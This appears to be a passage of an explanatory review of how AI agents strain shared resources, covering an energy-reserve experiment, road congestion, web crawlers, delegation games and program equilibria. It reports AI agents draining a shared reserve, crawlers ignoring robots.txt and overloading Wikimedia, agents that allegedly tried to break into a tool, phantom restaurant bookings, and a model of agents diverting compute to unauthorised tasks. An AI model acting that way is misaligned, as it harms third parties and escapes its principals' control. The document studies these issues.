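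The researchers varied only the refill rate. The shortfall was 0.8 times the fastest possible refill in the easiest condition, and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times in the others. They ran each of three models ten times per condition. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is how far the reserve was below half capacity on average. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and 1 means it was always empty.

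They also calculated what two kinds of ideal player would do. A planner picks one policy for all four customers to get the best total service. A self-interested player picks the policy that is best for its own customer, given the policies of the other three.

| Shortfall as a multiple of the fastest refill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
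| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested players, β = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested players, β = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner, β = 0.90 or 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents left the reserve alone when there was enough for everyone, so the set-up alone did not make them drain it. When there was not quite enough, all three models ran it down. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied the reserve, on average between round 14 and round 20 depending on the model. Customers then had to buy power from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

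The shortfall in that condition exceeded what the reserve could replace by only about 1.8 kWh a round, so the agents could have kept the reserve going if each had switched off roughly 0.5 of the 3 kWh it could spare.

Self-interested players with a β of 0.95 don't care about the other customers, but they still preserve the reserve because they want to draw on it later. At 0.90 they drain it. In the scarcest condition, their reserve gap falls sharply from 0.326 at a β of 0.92 to 0.038 at 0.93 and zero at 0.94. The AI agents' gaps correspond to β values between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, and that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion.

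A further check supports the same conclusion. When the researchers combined a fast refill with higher demand, so that the ratio was again 1.2, the AI agents' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. Self-interested players with a β of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.19, so the agents did much worse than even impatient players would have.

### Ignoring others and ignoring one's own future

An agent that ignores the costs it imposes on others may still plan well for its principal, but a short-sighted agent serves its principal badly because it overlooks some of the principal's later losses. The principal therefore has good reason to correct short-sightedness, but no selfish reason to make the agent count costs to others.

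An observer who sees only the state of the resource cannot tell whether rivalry or short-sightedness depleted it. In the fish war with α = 0.5, ten patient users with a β of 0.95 leave 8% of the stock. A short-sighted single owner with a β of about 0.17 would leave the same amount.

The benchmarks in the energy experiment point to both impatience and self-interest as causes of depletion. Self-interested players drain the reserve at a β of 0.90 but not at 0.95, and a planner preserves it even at 0.90. So the agents would not have emptied the reserve if they had been more patient or had counted the other customers' losses. The researchers stress that the costs of depletion fell on the same group that caused it, but this does not make them private costs. When one agent draws an extra kWh, all four customers share the later loss, and three of them had no part in the decision.

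The result at 0.95 is also hard to reconcile with the fish war, where patience hardly helped. They differ partly because the agents could request no more from the reserve than their customers needed that night, so they could not hoard, whereas a user in the fish war always wants more fish. The ideal players also had to choose fixed policies at the start, much like the fleets that file their plans in advance, so they could not become greedier when the reserve was full. Players who could react might have preserved less. A reserve gap of zero means only that the reserve stayed at least half full, which is easier than matching the planner's total payoff.

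Whether the AI agents were too impatient is also debatable, because they did not know how long a run would last. An agent that saw a one-in-ten chance of each round being the last would be right to use a β of 0.90, even if it cared about every remaining round equally. Within the run, the case against draining the reserve is also weaker than the empty reserves suggest. The benchmarks count a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so keeping the reserve half full for all 24 rounds in the scarcest condition would have been as bad for the four customers as buying roughly 20 kWh of grid power. The Gemini and Grok groups did worse than that, buying 39.7 and 28.4 kWh on average. The GPT groups bought 16.8 kWh, on top of whatever they switched off, so it is unclear whether draining the reserve had left them worse off by round 24, though it did leave them with an empty reserve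 for any later round.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have measured how the models value the future. They note that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Gemini's results offer some evidence for limited planning. When the researchers repeated the scarcest condition with the models set to reason for longer, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, although it still had instructions to look after only its own customer. GPT and Grok did not improve. A cleaner test would put a single agent in charge of all four customers. If that agent also drained the reserve, the externality could not be the reason.

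The experiment covers a narrow set of conditions. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, low-cost models, and more capable ones might plan further ahead. Every group consisted of identical agents, so the results don't show how a mixed group would behave. The agents also couldn't talk, agree on limits or fine each other. In Ostrom's experiments with people, talking alone made a large difference.

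## Congestion on roads, servers and booking systems

Congestion is an externality in which each user of a shared resource slows the others down. It lasts only as long as the heavy use does, so a traffic jam clears once enough people stop driving, whereas an overfished sea can take years to recover. A fish left in the sea can breed, but a driver who stays at home saves other people time only that day and does nothing for tomorrow's traffic.

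*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains that one more car may delay each of the others by only a few seconds, but that these delays add up to a substantial loss of time over a long line of traffic. Self-interested drivers will change routes to save themselves a minute even if this adds an hour to the total time people spend waiting.

### Two roads and the price of anarchy

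Pigou illustrated this with a pair of roads in 1920. In the modern version, the first road takes one hour however many people use it. The second takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes six minutes with a tenth of the traffic and an hour with all of it. Since the second road is never slower than the first, every self-interested driver takes it, and the trip takes everyone an hour.

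A planner would choose *x* to minimise the average time, which is (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x*, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The selfish outcome averages 60 minutes, which is 4/3 as long. Nobody loses from the planner's split, and half the drivers save 30 minutes, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because anyone on the first road could save half an hour by switching.

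With 4,000 drivers, each one on the second road adds 0.9 seconds to the journey of everyone else on it. When all of them use it, each driver causes the others a total delay of about an hour, as long as the driver's own journey. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces the explanation, that road users do not pay for the costs they impose on others, as far back as Jules Dupuit in 1849.

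In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a general measure of such losses, which Papadimitriou later named the price of anarchy. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 if the travel time on every road is constant or rises in a straight line with traffic. The limit holds for networks of any size and shape, and Pigou's two roads already reach it.

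The theorem assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If there are only a few users, all equally large, and each must send everything down one route, the limit rises from 4/3 to 2.5. Delays that rise steeply are a bigger problem. Many roads and servers work well until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. Suppose Pigou's second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour, but a planner could cut the average to 17 minutes by diverting about 21% of them to the first road. The ratio is now 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power rises. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that even then, the selfish drivers' total travel time is never more than a planner would need to route twice as much traffic.

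Estimates for real cities are lower. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) estimated a ratio between 1.11 and 1.22 from data on how thousands of Singaporean students travelled to school. For the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculated a ratio of exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. It then rose above 1 and fell back towards 1 as traffic became very heavy.

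*Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) notes that the price of anarchy can be close to 1 even in a city stuck in severe jams. With four times as many drivers on Pigou's original two roads, three-quarters of them would take the first road and everyone would still need an hour. The best split would save only 6% of the total time, because there is little spare room to send anyone to. The ratio compares ways of routing a fixed number of trips, so it leaves out what people would gain from fewer trips.

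### How a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road can make every driver's journey longer. In a simple example from Roughgarden and Tardos, commuters can reach a city by either of two routes. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge, which takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, and then follows a wide road that always takes an hour. The southern route has an identical bridge and road in the opposite order. Half the drivers choose each route, and everyone takes 90 minutes.

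The city then builds a short link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, which takes no time to drive. The first commuter to try it crosses each bridge in half an hour and arrives after an hour. A bridge never takes longer than an hour, so using the link is never slower than staying on a wide road, whatever the other drivers do. Eventually everyone uses it, so each bridge takes an hour and the journey takes two. A driver who goes back to one of the old routes also needs two hours.

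The link has added 30 minutes to every commuter's trip. A planner would leave it empty and keep the average at 90 minutes, so the ratio is again 4/3. A navigation agent that told its client to avoid the link would never save that client any time, even though all the clients would be better off if nobody could use it. Roughgarden and Tardos also describe a mechanical version, a weight hanging from strings and springs, in which cutting a taut string makes the weight rise.

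### Navigation apps

Drivers chose their routes selfishly before they had apps, but an app that finds each customer the quickest route gives them better information. A small share of drivers with that information can be enough to bring about the selfish equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a freeway in Pasadena, California, with local roads on either side. As app use rose, more drivers left the freeway, until all the routes took equally long at about 17% app use.

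The app's users benefit from these detours, and drivers who stay on the freeway may benefit too, but people who live along the local roads are worse off. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists harms including noise, pollution, danger outside schools and road repairs that local authorities have to fund. It relies on press reports, such as a 2017 *New York Times* article about neighbourhoods full of diverted cars. These reports show that the problem exists in some places but not how large it is overall.

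In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took real route recommendations from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of cars that followed them from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge. At full adoption, cars used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than with no adoption, because the services kept recommending the same ones.

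In heavy traffic, the navigation services cut carbon dioxide emissions at first, but the benefit often shrank as more cars followed them. In Rome, emissions were lowest at 20% to 70% adoption, depending on the service, and averaged 3.3% less than with no adoption. At higher adoption, four of the services eventually raised emissions above the starting level, by 0.5% for TomTom's fastest routes and by 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still reduced emissions by 19–22% when every car used them, because they sent traffic to major roads that had been fairly empty.

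The first users of an app may therefore help other drivers by avoiding busy roads, while later ones crowd the alternatives. TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs travel time against fuel use, followed much the same pattern. An agent that pursues an environmental goal for its own client's trip still ignores the fuel that other cars burn in the queue behind that client.

These results are simulated, and the sign of the effect depends partly on how well the researchers modelled drivers without apps. They also asked the services for routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions. A live service would detect a jam forming and send some drivers elsewhere, so the simulation may exaggerate the crowding. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another simulation, in which routes close to the social optimum reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, saving each driver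 between one and three minutes. Few drivers would have reason to change apps for such a small saving per trip.

No driver in these studies breaks a rule, and each app does what its user wants. Navigation comes closest of the cases in this section to the pure argument, because the people who cause the delay are largely the ones who suffer it.

### Crawlers and the servers they use

A web server can handle only so many requests at once, and most public sites don't charge for them. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically for search engines, AI training and, increasingly, AI assistants that look something up for a user. The site pays for the computing needed to supply the crawlers' operators with data.

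Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that the bandwidth Wikipedia and its sister sites use for images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scraping for AI models. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently viewed pages in data centres near its readers, which works well because people tend to read the same things. Automated visits cost more to serve, they explained, because crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that only the core data centre holds. Crawlers accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive to serve.

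Readers noticed the effect only occasionally. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute debate video on Wikimedia's servers, and for about an hour some of its internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly. Mueller and colleagues argue that crawlers had already used up much of the spare capacity for such a surge. The steadier cost falls on the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the sites, and therefore on its donors. *Mining the commons* argues that these donors unwittingly subsidise commercial AI training.

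The Foundation may have contributed to the problem. In a comment on the post, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so even a considerate company had to fetch them one at a time. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape text that is available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer a tool that works on any website.

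Crawlers put a heavy load on git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux. Anyone can copy the project's entire history, about 1.48 million changes, with one command. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes crawlers that instead request a separate web page for each change, in each of about 922 near-identical copies of the project. Producing these pages constantly occupies 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores, which is more computing than all legitimate use combined. Each crawler's operator would have to do a little programming to copy the project properly, and has no reason to bother while the server's time is free.

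Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% of requests are legitimate, assuming that hardly any human wants an old change from an abandoned copy. The site still usually responds quickly. When it goes down, the usual cause is a badly designed software-testing system that downloads the same code to many machines at once. Human visitors mainly notice the defences. Their browsers must solve a small mathematical puzzle before entering, which takes a phone several seconds, and the administrators are removing features that crawlers abuse. A third of the roughly six million daily requests now come from visitors that solve the puzzle, and many of those are evidently crawlers.

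*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that crawlers slow down Codeberg, a non-profit code host, for everyone and take up its administrators' time, but it does not give the size of the load. OSNews' *The day I logged 1 in every 2000 public IPv4* describes how someone who ran a few services for friends received more than five million requests in 24 hours from about two million addresses. This is one person's account, and it is hard to establish who was behind so many disguised addresses. Heavy automated use does not always involve AI. CNews' *Репозитории открытого кода на грани выживания* (2026) reports that 1% of addresses generate 82% of the load on Maven Central, a free library of Java software, largely because companies repeatedly download the same components.

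Precise traffic trends are hard to establish because many bots imitate human visitors. *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) reported that automated page views were still rising, but the Foundation declined to publish year-on-year changes in human readership. It had improved its bot detection twice since early 2025 and could not apply the latest method to data more than 90 days old.

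### Crawlers that ignore the rules

A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages it wants crawlers to avoid, but nothing forces crawlers to comply. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because impostors were using their names. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), AI search crawlers scored 0.895 out of 1 for waiting 30 seconds between pages, but 0.348 for staying away when the file told them to.

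Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the software that fetches a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question. Only Anthropic's requested robots.txt first. OpenAI says the file may not apply when a human starts the request. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the software that skipped the file did not enter any forbidden pages. None of the services waited when a struggling server sent an instruction to try again later. xAI's service typically sent six requests per question, several at the same time, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one. All three companies also reused a page fetched for one user to answer others, which spares the website some requests.

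Better-designed crawlers would remove part of the load. If xAI's software sent one request per question, its traffic to websites would fall by five-sixths. But if fifty companies each downloaded a whole site with permission and at a considerate rate, the site would still pay for fifty downloads. That remaining cost is an externality. Unlike the cost of overfishing, it falls mostly on others, in this case hosts, donors and readers. Crawler operators suffer from one another's traffic only when the server slows down or the host blocks them all, so they may well benefit overall even when everyone else loses.

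The most serious incident fits the argument less well. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), agents that it believes OpenAI operated made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, its database of facts. The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage, which Entrevue's *Des agents IA d’OpenAI ont submergé Wikipedia de millions de requêtes* dates to 7–11 May 2026. Some of the agents also tried to break into a note-taking tool. OpenAI said that it was investigating with the Foundation's help. OpenAI did not bear the harm to Wikidata's other users, but that harm did not require many separate principals, and a single company could have prevented it by controlling its own agents.

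### Bug reports and bookings

People's attention can get congested too. Volunteers who maintain free software have to read each report of a security flaw, and AI has made plausible reports very easy to write. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to the project were worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. A sender could hope for a reward of up to several thousand dollars, while several volunteers might spend an hour or more on a false report. People reporting real flaws had to wait longer as a result.

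These are one maintainer's figures, and they imply that most of the useless reports were not obviously the work of AI. A false report is also a mistake, which better checking by the sender would prevent. The congestion argument applies more directly to accurate reports. If many agents found real but trivial flaws and each reported them immediately, they could bury an urgent report without any of them making an error.

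Booking systems ration places in advance, so an agent can take up capacity that its client never uses. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people cannot get a table, although restaurants that are officially full have empty ones.

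Suppose 100 parties want dinner and there are 100 tables. Each party's agent tries to reserve two, so that its client can choose later. The first 50 agents take all the tables. If they cancel the spare ones too late for anyone else to book, 50 parties go without dinner and 50 tables stay empty, all to give the other 50 parties a little extra choice. If the restaurants forbid double bookings, these agents are breaking a rule that the restaurants can try to enforce, but if there is no such rule and cancelling is free, the agents that double-booked have served their clients well.

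## What changes when people delegate to agents

The agents that double-booked were loyal to their clients, but other people went without dinner. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call it a control problem when an agent fails to serve its principal, and a cooperation problem when agents fail to work well together. They measure the two separately in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

### Loyal agents with conflicting interests

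In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road for their passengers. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beachfront instead, they would get 8 between them, and tossing a coin for the motorway would give each an average of 4.

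If a car takes another road when its passenger would have preferred the beachfront, that is a control problem. But if both cars choose roads according to their passengers' preferences, neither has made a mistake, and making them follow those preferences more closely would change nothing.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that two perfectly loyal and competent agents can still lose their principals almost everything they could have gained. Suppose each principal gets $100 if both agents hold back and $1 if neither does. If only one holds back, its principal gets nothing and the other principal gets $101. Holding back costs an agent's own principal $1 whatever the other agent does, so neither agent holds back, and each principal gets $1 instead of $100.

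Similar interests do not always help. Sourbut and colleagues also proved this, and the traveller's dilemma illustrates it. Two agents each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and each principal receives the lower amount. If the amounts differ, the principal whose agent named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Both principals want high numbers, yet each agent gains by naming one dollar less than the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $2.

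Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' average loss. The limit is the sum of a term for disloyalty, a term for the agents' mistakes and a term for failed cooperation, plus a correction in case the agents give some principals more weight than others. The cooperation term is (1 − *C*)(*w*\* − *w*₀), where *w*\* is the best average payoff the agents could achieve, *w*₀ is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *C* is the share of the gap between them that the agents close. Perfect loyalty removes the disloyalty term but doesn't change the cooperation term. For the two cars, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1, however loyal they are.

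The theorem can't be used to predict whether agents will cooperate, because *C* only measures how well they cooperated, whether through communication, commitments or institutions. Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which better control and better cooperation both raised the principals' payoffs, but they generated the games' payoffs randomly, so the results are weak evidence about any particular market or resource.

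Users can even earn more when their agents are disloyal. Take the fishing model with two users, where *A* (what a day would earn on an unfished ground) is $120 and *b* (how much each day fished by either agent lowers daily earnings) is $1. Two loyal agents fish for 40 days each, and each user earns $1,600. If both agents were lazy and stopped after 36 days, each user would earn $1,728. Each user would still want to replace their lazy agent, since a loyal one could earn them $1,764 by fishing for 42 days while the other agent stayed at 36.

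### Aggressive instructions

A principal may do better still with an agent that is more aggressive than the principal. John Vickers made this argument about firms in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) worked it out for two firms that sell the same product. Each owner cares only about profit but pays a manager partly on sales, so the manager sells more than a profit-maximiser would. The rival manager knows this and sells less, which leaves more of the market for the first firm.

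Their model has the same form as the fishing model, with output in place of days. Suppose a user tells an agent to act as if each day of fishing earned $24 more than it does. If a day costs $40 in fuel and wages, this is the same as telling the agent to count only $16 of the cost. The agent fishes for 56 days instead of 40, and the other user's agent, which has ordinary instructions, does best by cutting back to 32. The first user's income rises from $1,600 to $1,792, but the other user can give their own agent the same instruction.

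| | User 2 gives ordinary instructions | User 2 adds $24 |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 gives ordinary instructions | $1,600 each | User 1: $1,024; user 2: $1,792 |
| User 1 adds $24 | User 1: $1,792; user 2: $1,024 | $1,152 each |

The two users face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by adding the $24 whatever the other does, and when both add it, neither could gain by choosing a different amount. Each agent then fishes for 48 days. Total fishing rises from 2/3 to 4/5 of *A*/*b*, and the users keep 64% of the possible surplus, down from 89%.

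The effect grows with the number of users. When one of *N* users makes an agent fish for an extra day, the other agents cut back, and total fishing rises by only 1/*N* of a day. The user therefore counts only 1/*N* of the harm to their own earnings and keeps adding days until *A* − *bX* = *bx*ᵢ/*N*. Summing over all users gives *X* = *N*²*A*/(*b*(*N*² + 1)), the same total as *N*² users with ordinary instructions. Ten users would do as much damage as a hundred with ordinary instructions. In the earlier example with ten users, each user's income would fall from $100 to about $12.

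Fershtman and Judd proved that owners distort their managers' incentives less as the number of firms grows. Here too, the best addition falls from 20% of *A* with two users to 9% with ten. But the damage does not shrink, because ten users have so little surplus left to lose.

All this depends on each side seeing the other's instructions. If the second user's agent did not know about the extra $24, it would still fish for 40 days. The first agent would then fish for 52, and its principal would earn $1,456, less than with ordinary instructions. The instructions also have to be binding. Once the other agent has cut back to 32 days, the first user would like to withdraw the $24 secretly and fish for 44 days, which would earn $1,936. Fershtman and Judd thought it reasonable to assume that managers know one another's contracts, since firms seldom change them and repeated dealings would reveal them.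 An AI agent's instructions are usually private, and its principal can rewrite them in seconds. Rivals might still infer them from months of behaviour, or a company might publish them.

The result also depends on how rivals respond. If firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then want less aggressive managers, and that prices move towards the monopoly level, which benefits the firms and hurts their customers. When firms compete on quantity, aggressive managers hurt the firms but benefit customers, as extra output did in Cournot's model.

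### What is different about AI agents

None of this is specific to AI, since human managers can take aggressive instructions too. But AI agents may change how many parties use a resource, how fast they react and what restrains them.

Reid and colleagues observe that agents are now easy enough for anyone to deploy. This could bring in more users, and in the fishing model each additional user shrinks the surplus. However, the number of separate interests matters, not the number of programs. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation whose agents share a daily allowance for an online service and use it up well before the day ends. The organisation bears that loss itself and can give each agent a quota, so this is a problem of control. If ten organisations shared the allowance, they would first have to agree on the quotas.

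Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents before a human can intervene. But agents' speed also leaves less time to profit from breaking an agreement. On the restocked fishing ground, groups of up to 73 users with a discount factor of 0.95 a year could sustain the best outcome if they responded to cheating once a year. If the ground restocked every day and agents responded within a day, the same formula would allow more than 28,000 users. This assumes that the agents can see total use accurately and that their principals have reached an agreement to enforce.

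A human broker who breaks the rules may lose a job or a licence. Dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent, which may exist only for the length of one task. A penalty on its principal can still work, because a loyal agent that knows about the penalty will count it as a cost. But replacing the broker with an AI agent removes any restraint that came from the broker's own reputation, fear or conscience. Some of the cooperation in Ostrom's experiments probably came from such restraint, since people kept promises that nobody could enforce.

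People also leave a lot out of their instructions because they expect an employee to know it already. Reid and colleagues use the term *specification-execution gap* for the difference between what a principal meant and how the agent interpreted the instruction when acting. An AI agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct, and even if told them, it may struggle to balance them against its other instructions. For example, a company might have promised to deal fairly with its trading partners, while its agent treats the task as getting the lowest price by any means. Reid and colleagues think this gap makes AI agents especially likely to overuse shared resources, because an agent may overlook the need to conserve a resource that its instructions don't mention.

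When a principal would have wanted restraint but did not ask for it, an agent that harms others has not served its principal faithfully. The harm is the same as if the principal had not cared, but it is easier to prevent because the principal has a reason to add the missing instruction. How often AI agents overlook other people's interests in practice has to be measured by experiment.

These concerns are mostly about the future. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Most used agents for internal work that people or programs could check, or gave narrow tasks to agents that dealt with outsiders. Walmart already used AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators were still human.

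### Investors who price a risk but do not reduce it

In Pinter's model of disobedient agents, each agent values both its firm's profit and a score it gets from an unauthorised task. The more computing capacity the agents divert to that task, the more likely a loss to the whole economy becomes.

Market prices discourage diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI services make additional useful work more profitable, so the agents have a reason to return some capacity to it. But the common loss destroys part of the firms' income without affecting the agents' scores. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, and they divert more. For one choice of parameters, the model has three equilibria, in which agents divert about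 3%, 35% and 87% of all capacity, so expectations of high diversion can be self-fulfilling.

The investors who pay for this capacity know about the risk. They can trade claims that pay out only if the loss occurs, or only if it does not, so the price of a firm's future profits reflects the firm's exposure. But each investor takes the probability of the loss as given.

Pricing each firm's own exposure to a common loss is not enough. Suppose the loss would cost each of 1,000 firms $1 million, and one additional computer raises the probability of the loss by 0.001 percentage points. The computer's owner bears an extra expected cost of $10, but the cost to all the firms together is $10,000. An insurer covering the owner's $1 million exposure would have reason to raise the premium by only $10. In Pinter's baseline model, the risk does not even directly lower what investors will pay for a given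 stream of profits. Profits are smaller after a loss, but households are also poorer and value each dollar more, and the two effects cancel out under the preferences Pinter assumes.

In the one-sector model, investors install too much capacity for three reasons. Extra capacity leads to more diversion, which makes the common loss more likely. The higher risk then encourages still more diversion. And when all firms expand together, they drive up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. The wage rise alone would only move income from owners to workers, but here it also changes what the agents do. In Pinter's numerical example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best.

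Owners could pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. Pinter found that moving some spending from new capacity to checks can make people better off, but that more checking by all firms does not necessarily do so, partly because it raises wages and so reduces the reward for useful work. If owners could stop diversion completely, private investment would match the social optimum.

A charge on AI capacity could backfire in an economy with several sectors. Pinter describes an economy that makes software and consumer devices. Extra AI capacity for devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws software agents back to useful work. This can reduce total diversion, so a charge on capacity may help in one sector and do harm in the other. The size of all these effects is unknown. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central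 answers implied fairly low diversion and little extra diversion from the common risk, but these values are guesses rather than measurements.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Delegation can also make cooperation easier. In Fershtman and Judd's model, each manager's contract depends only on that firm's own profits and sales. If each principal could instead make its agent's instructions depend on the other agent's instructions, the two might be able to cooperate even in a single season.

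The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs is called a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

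The two fishers with *A* at $120 could each submit a program that fishes for 30 days if the other program is identical and for 40 days if it isn't. Both would then fish for 30 days and earn $1,800. A fisher who submitted a different program would face an opponent that fishes for 40 days, and could earn at most $1,600. So neither gains by switching, even if they will never meet again. A human fisher acting without a program could promise to fish for 30 days but could not prove that they would keep the promise.

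Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Two programs that always fish for 40 days would also be in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even if they follow the same strategy. The paper constructs programs that cooperate using mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour, so their code need not match.

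Another solution is for a program to simulate its opponent. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. If both programs work like this, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 steps on average, one of them cooperates straight away. Each earlier program copies that choice, so both players cooperate. This simple method fails with three players because each simulation would usually have to start two more, and the number could grow without end.

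Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, similar to those for repeated games. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. The players may therefore disagree about which outcome to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway has no reason to agree to this.

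In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that players can make without settling this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that principals give their representatives so that no principal ends up worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the drivers first commit to an outcome for each combination of choices, then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper.

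| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Without compensation, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for that driver. But conceding gives the two drivers their highest combined payoff, so under the agreement the second driver concedes and the first pays compensation. If both write "dare", they choose at random between crashing and both swerving, with odds that give each an average of −2.

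Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they make the same choices, neither loses and at least one gains. The main assumption is that their choices will stay the same. The two games are equivalent in theory, but real agents might dare more often when a crash is less harmful.

Principals may not need to show each other all their code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check later, such as not using certain actions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute what they would do by default, then switch to an outcome that is better for both if the default would be wasteful.

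The power to make commitments can also cause harm. If one fisher could commit to 60 days before the other decided, the other would do best with 30, and the first would earn $1,800 to the other's $900. If each committed to 60 days without knowing the other had, they would fish for a total of 120 days and earn nothing. Cooperation between agents can also hurt outsiders. Two firms could use the fishers' program to restrict their output and raise prices, at their customers' expense. Fershtman and Judd noted that even paying a manager to increase a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it would make collusion easier.

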